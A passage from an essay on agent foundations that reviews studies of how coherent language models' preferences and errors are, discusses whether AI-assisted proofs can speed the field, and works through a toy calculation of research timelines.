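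Part of this coherence comes from the method. Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the two options, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent, though an observer might have called it inconsistent.

Early in 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied longer tasks and got less orderly results. They ran models on the same problems repeatedly and separated consistent errors from errors that varied between runs. They measured incoherence as the share of total error that comes from this variation. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake, as a model competently pursuing the wrong goal might, and 1 for a model whose errors average out. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

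Both results can be true, because a model, like a person, can have stable opinions and still do a long job erratically. The longer tasks are the better test of whether theorems about agents that pursue goals over many steps apply to these models, and on those tasks larger models were not clearly more like ideal agents than smaller ones. Newer models complete much longer tasks, so the measurements need repeating.

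Another kind of test is prediction. Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction is designed for sequences produced by random computer programs. Cole Wyeth, another commenter on *Agent foundations*, had expected language models to predict such sequences fairly well, even without training for it. He reported that they apparently could, and mentioned a study by Peter Bloem in which a network predicted text better if it was first trained on similar sequences. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and many methods of prediction would do fairly well at the same task. But his expectation is an example of what Showell asked for, a prediction about existing systems that came from a theory of ideal ones.

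### When proofs are cheap and time is short

AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce, so researchers can try many transfers that would once have taken a graduate student a year each, and quickly find out which ones fail. But easier proofs don't remove the gap between ideal agents and real ones. A proof checker would have accepted a formal version of Conant and Ashby's argument even though its definition counts a constant thermostat as a model. People noticed this problem by comparing the definition with what they mean by "model". AI systems can help by deriving the consequences of a definition. For instance, an AI system might have found within hours that the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism required agents to ignore suffering. But somebody still has to recognize that a consequence is unacceptable and decide which assumption to change.

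In a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported that language models worked best as an improved search engine. They could sometimes complete a technically dense proof by combining known facts, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. The researcher was still testing that summer's models. This assessment now looks too pessimistic about proofs, given Claude's later work on the Riemann hypothesis.

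Definitions may come to take less work too, but probably more slowly in agent foundations than in number theory. Number theorists can judge a new definition by whether it helps prove theorems they already want. Agent foundations has few such theorems, so researchers have to judge a definition partly by whether it fits real agents, which takes measurements or good judgment.

This matters because many successful transfers were slow. Sullivan's theorem on wandering domains came 21 years after the Ahlfors theorem that inspired it, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 57 years after Stepanov's.

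A simple calculation shows how much depends on the part of the work that AI speeds up. Suppose a program would take 40 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding in each year. Its chance of succeeding within T years is

1 − e^(−T/40),

which is about 7% for three years. If AI makes all the work ten times faster, the average falls to 4 years and the chance rises to 53%. But suppose that half of the 40 years would have gone into finding the right definitions, and that AI speeds up only the other half. The average then falls only to 22 years, and the same formula gives a chance of about 13%.

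The numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years should leave routine proofs to AI systems and spend their own time choosing definitions and checking assumptions against real models. They also have more reason to favor programs with settled definitions or useful by-products over programs that help only once a complete theory exists.

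The person who started the 2026 discussion thought that theoretical work was probably too slow if powerful AI arrives soon, and that warning the public and politicians mattered more for now. They also thought an AI-assisted attempt at the theory was "probably worth trying", since it was easy enough for anyone to try. Both opinions are reasonable, because an easy attempt can be worth making even if nobody should rely on the theory to arrive in time.
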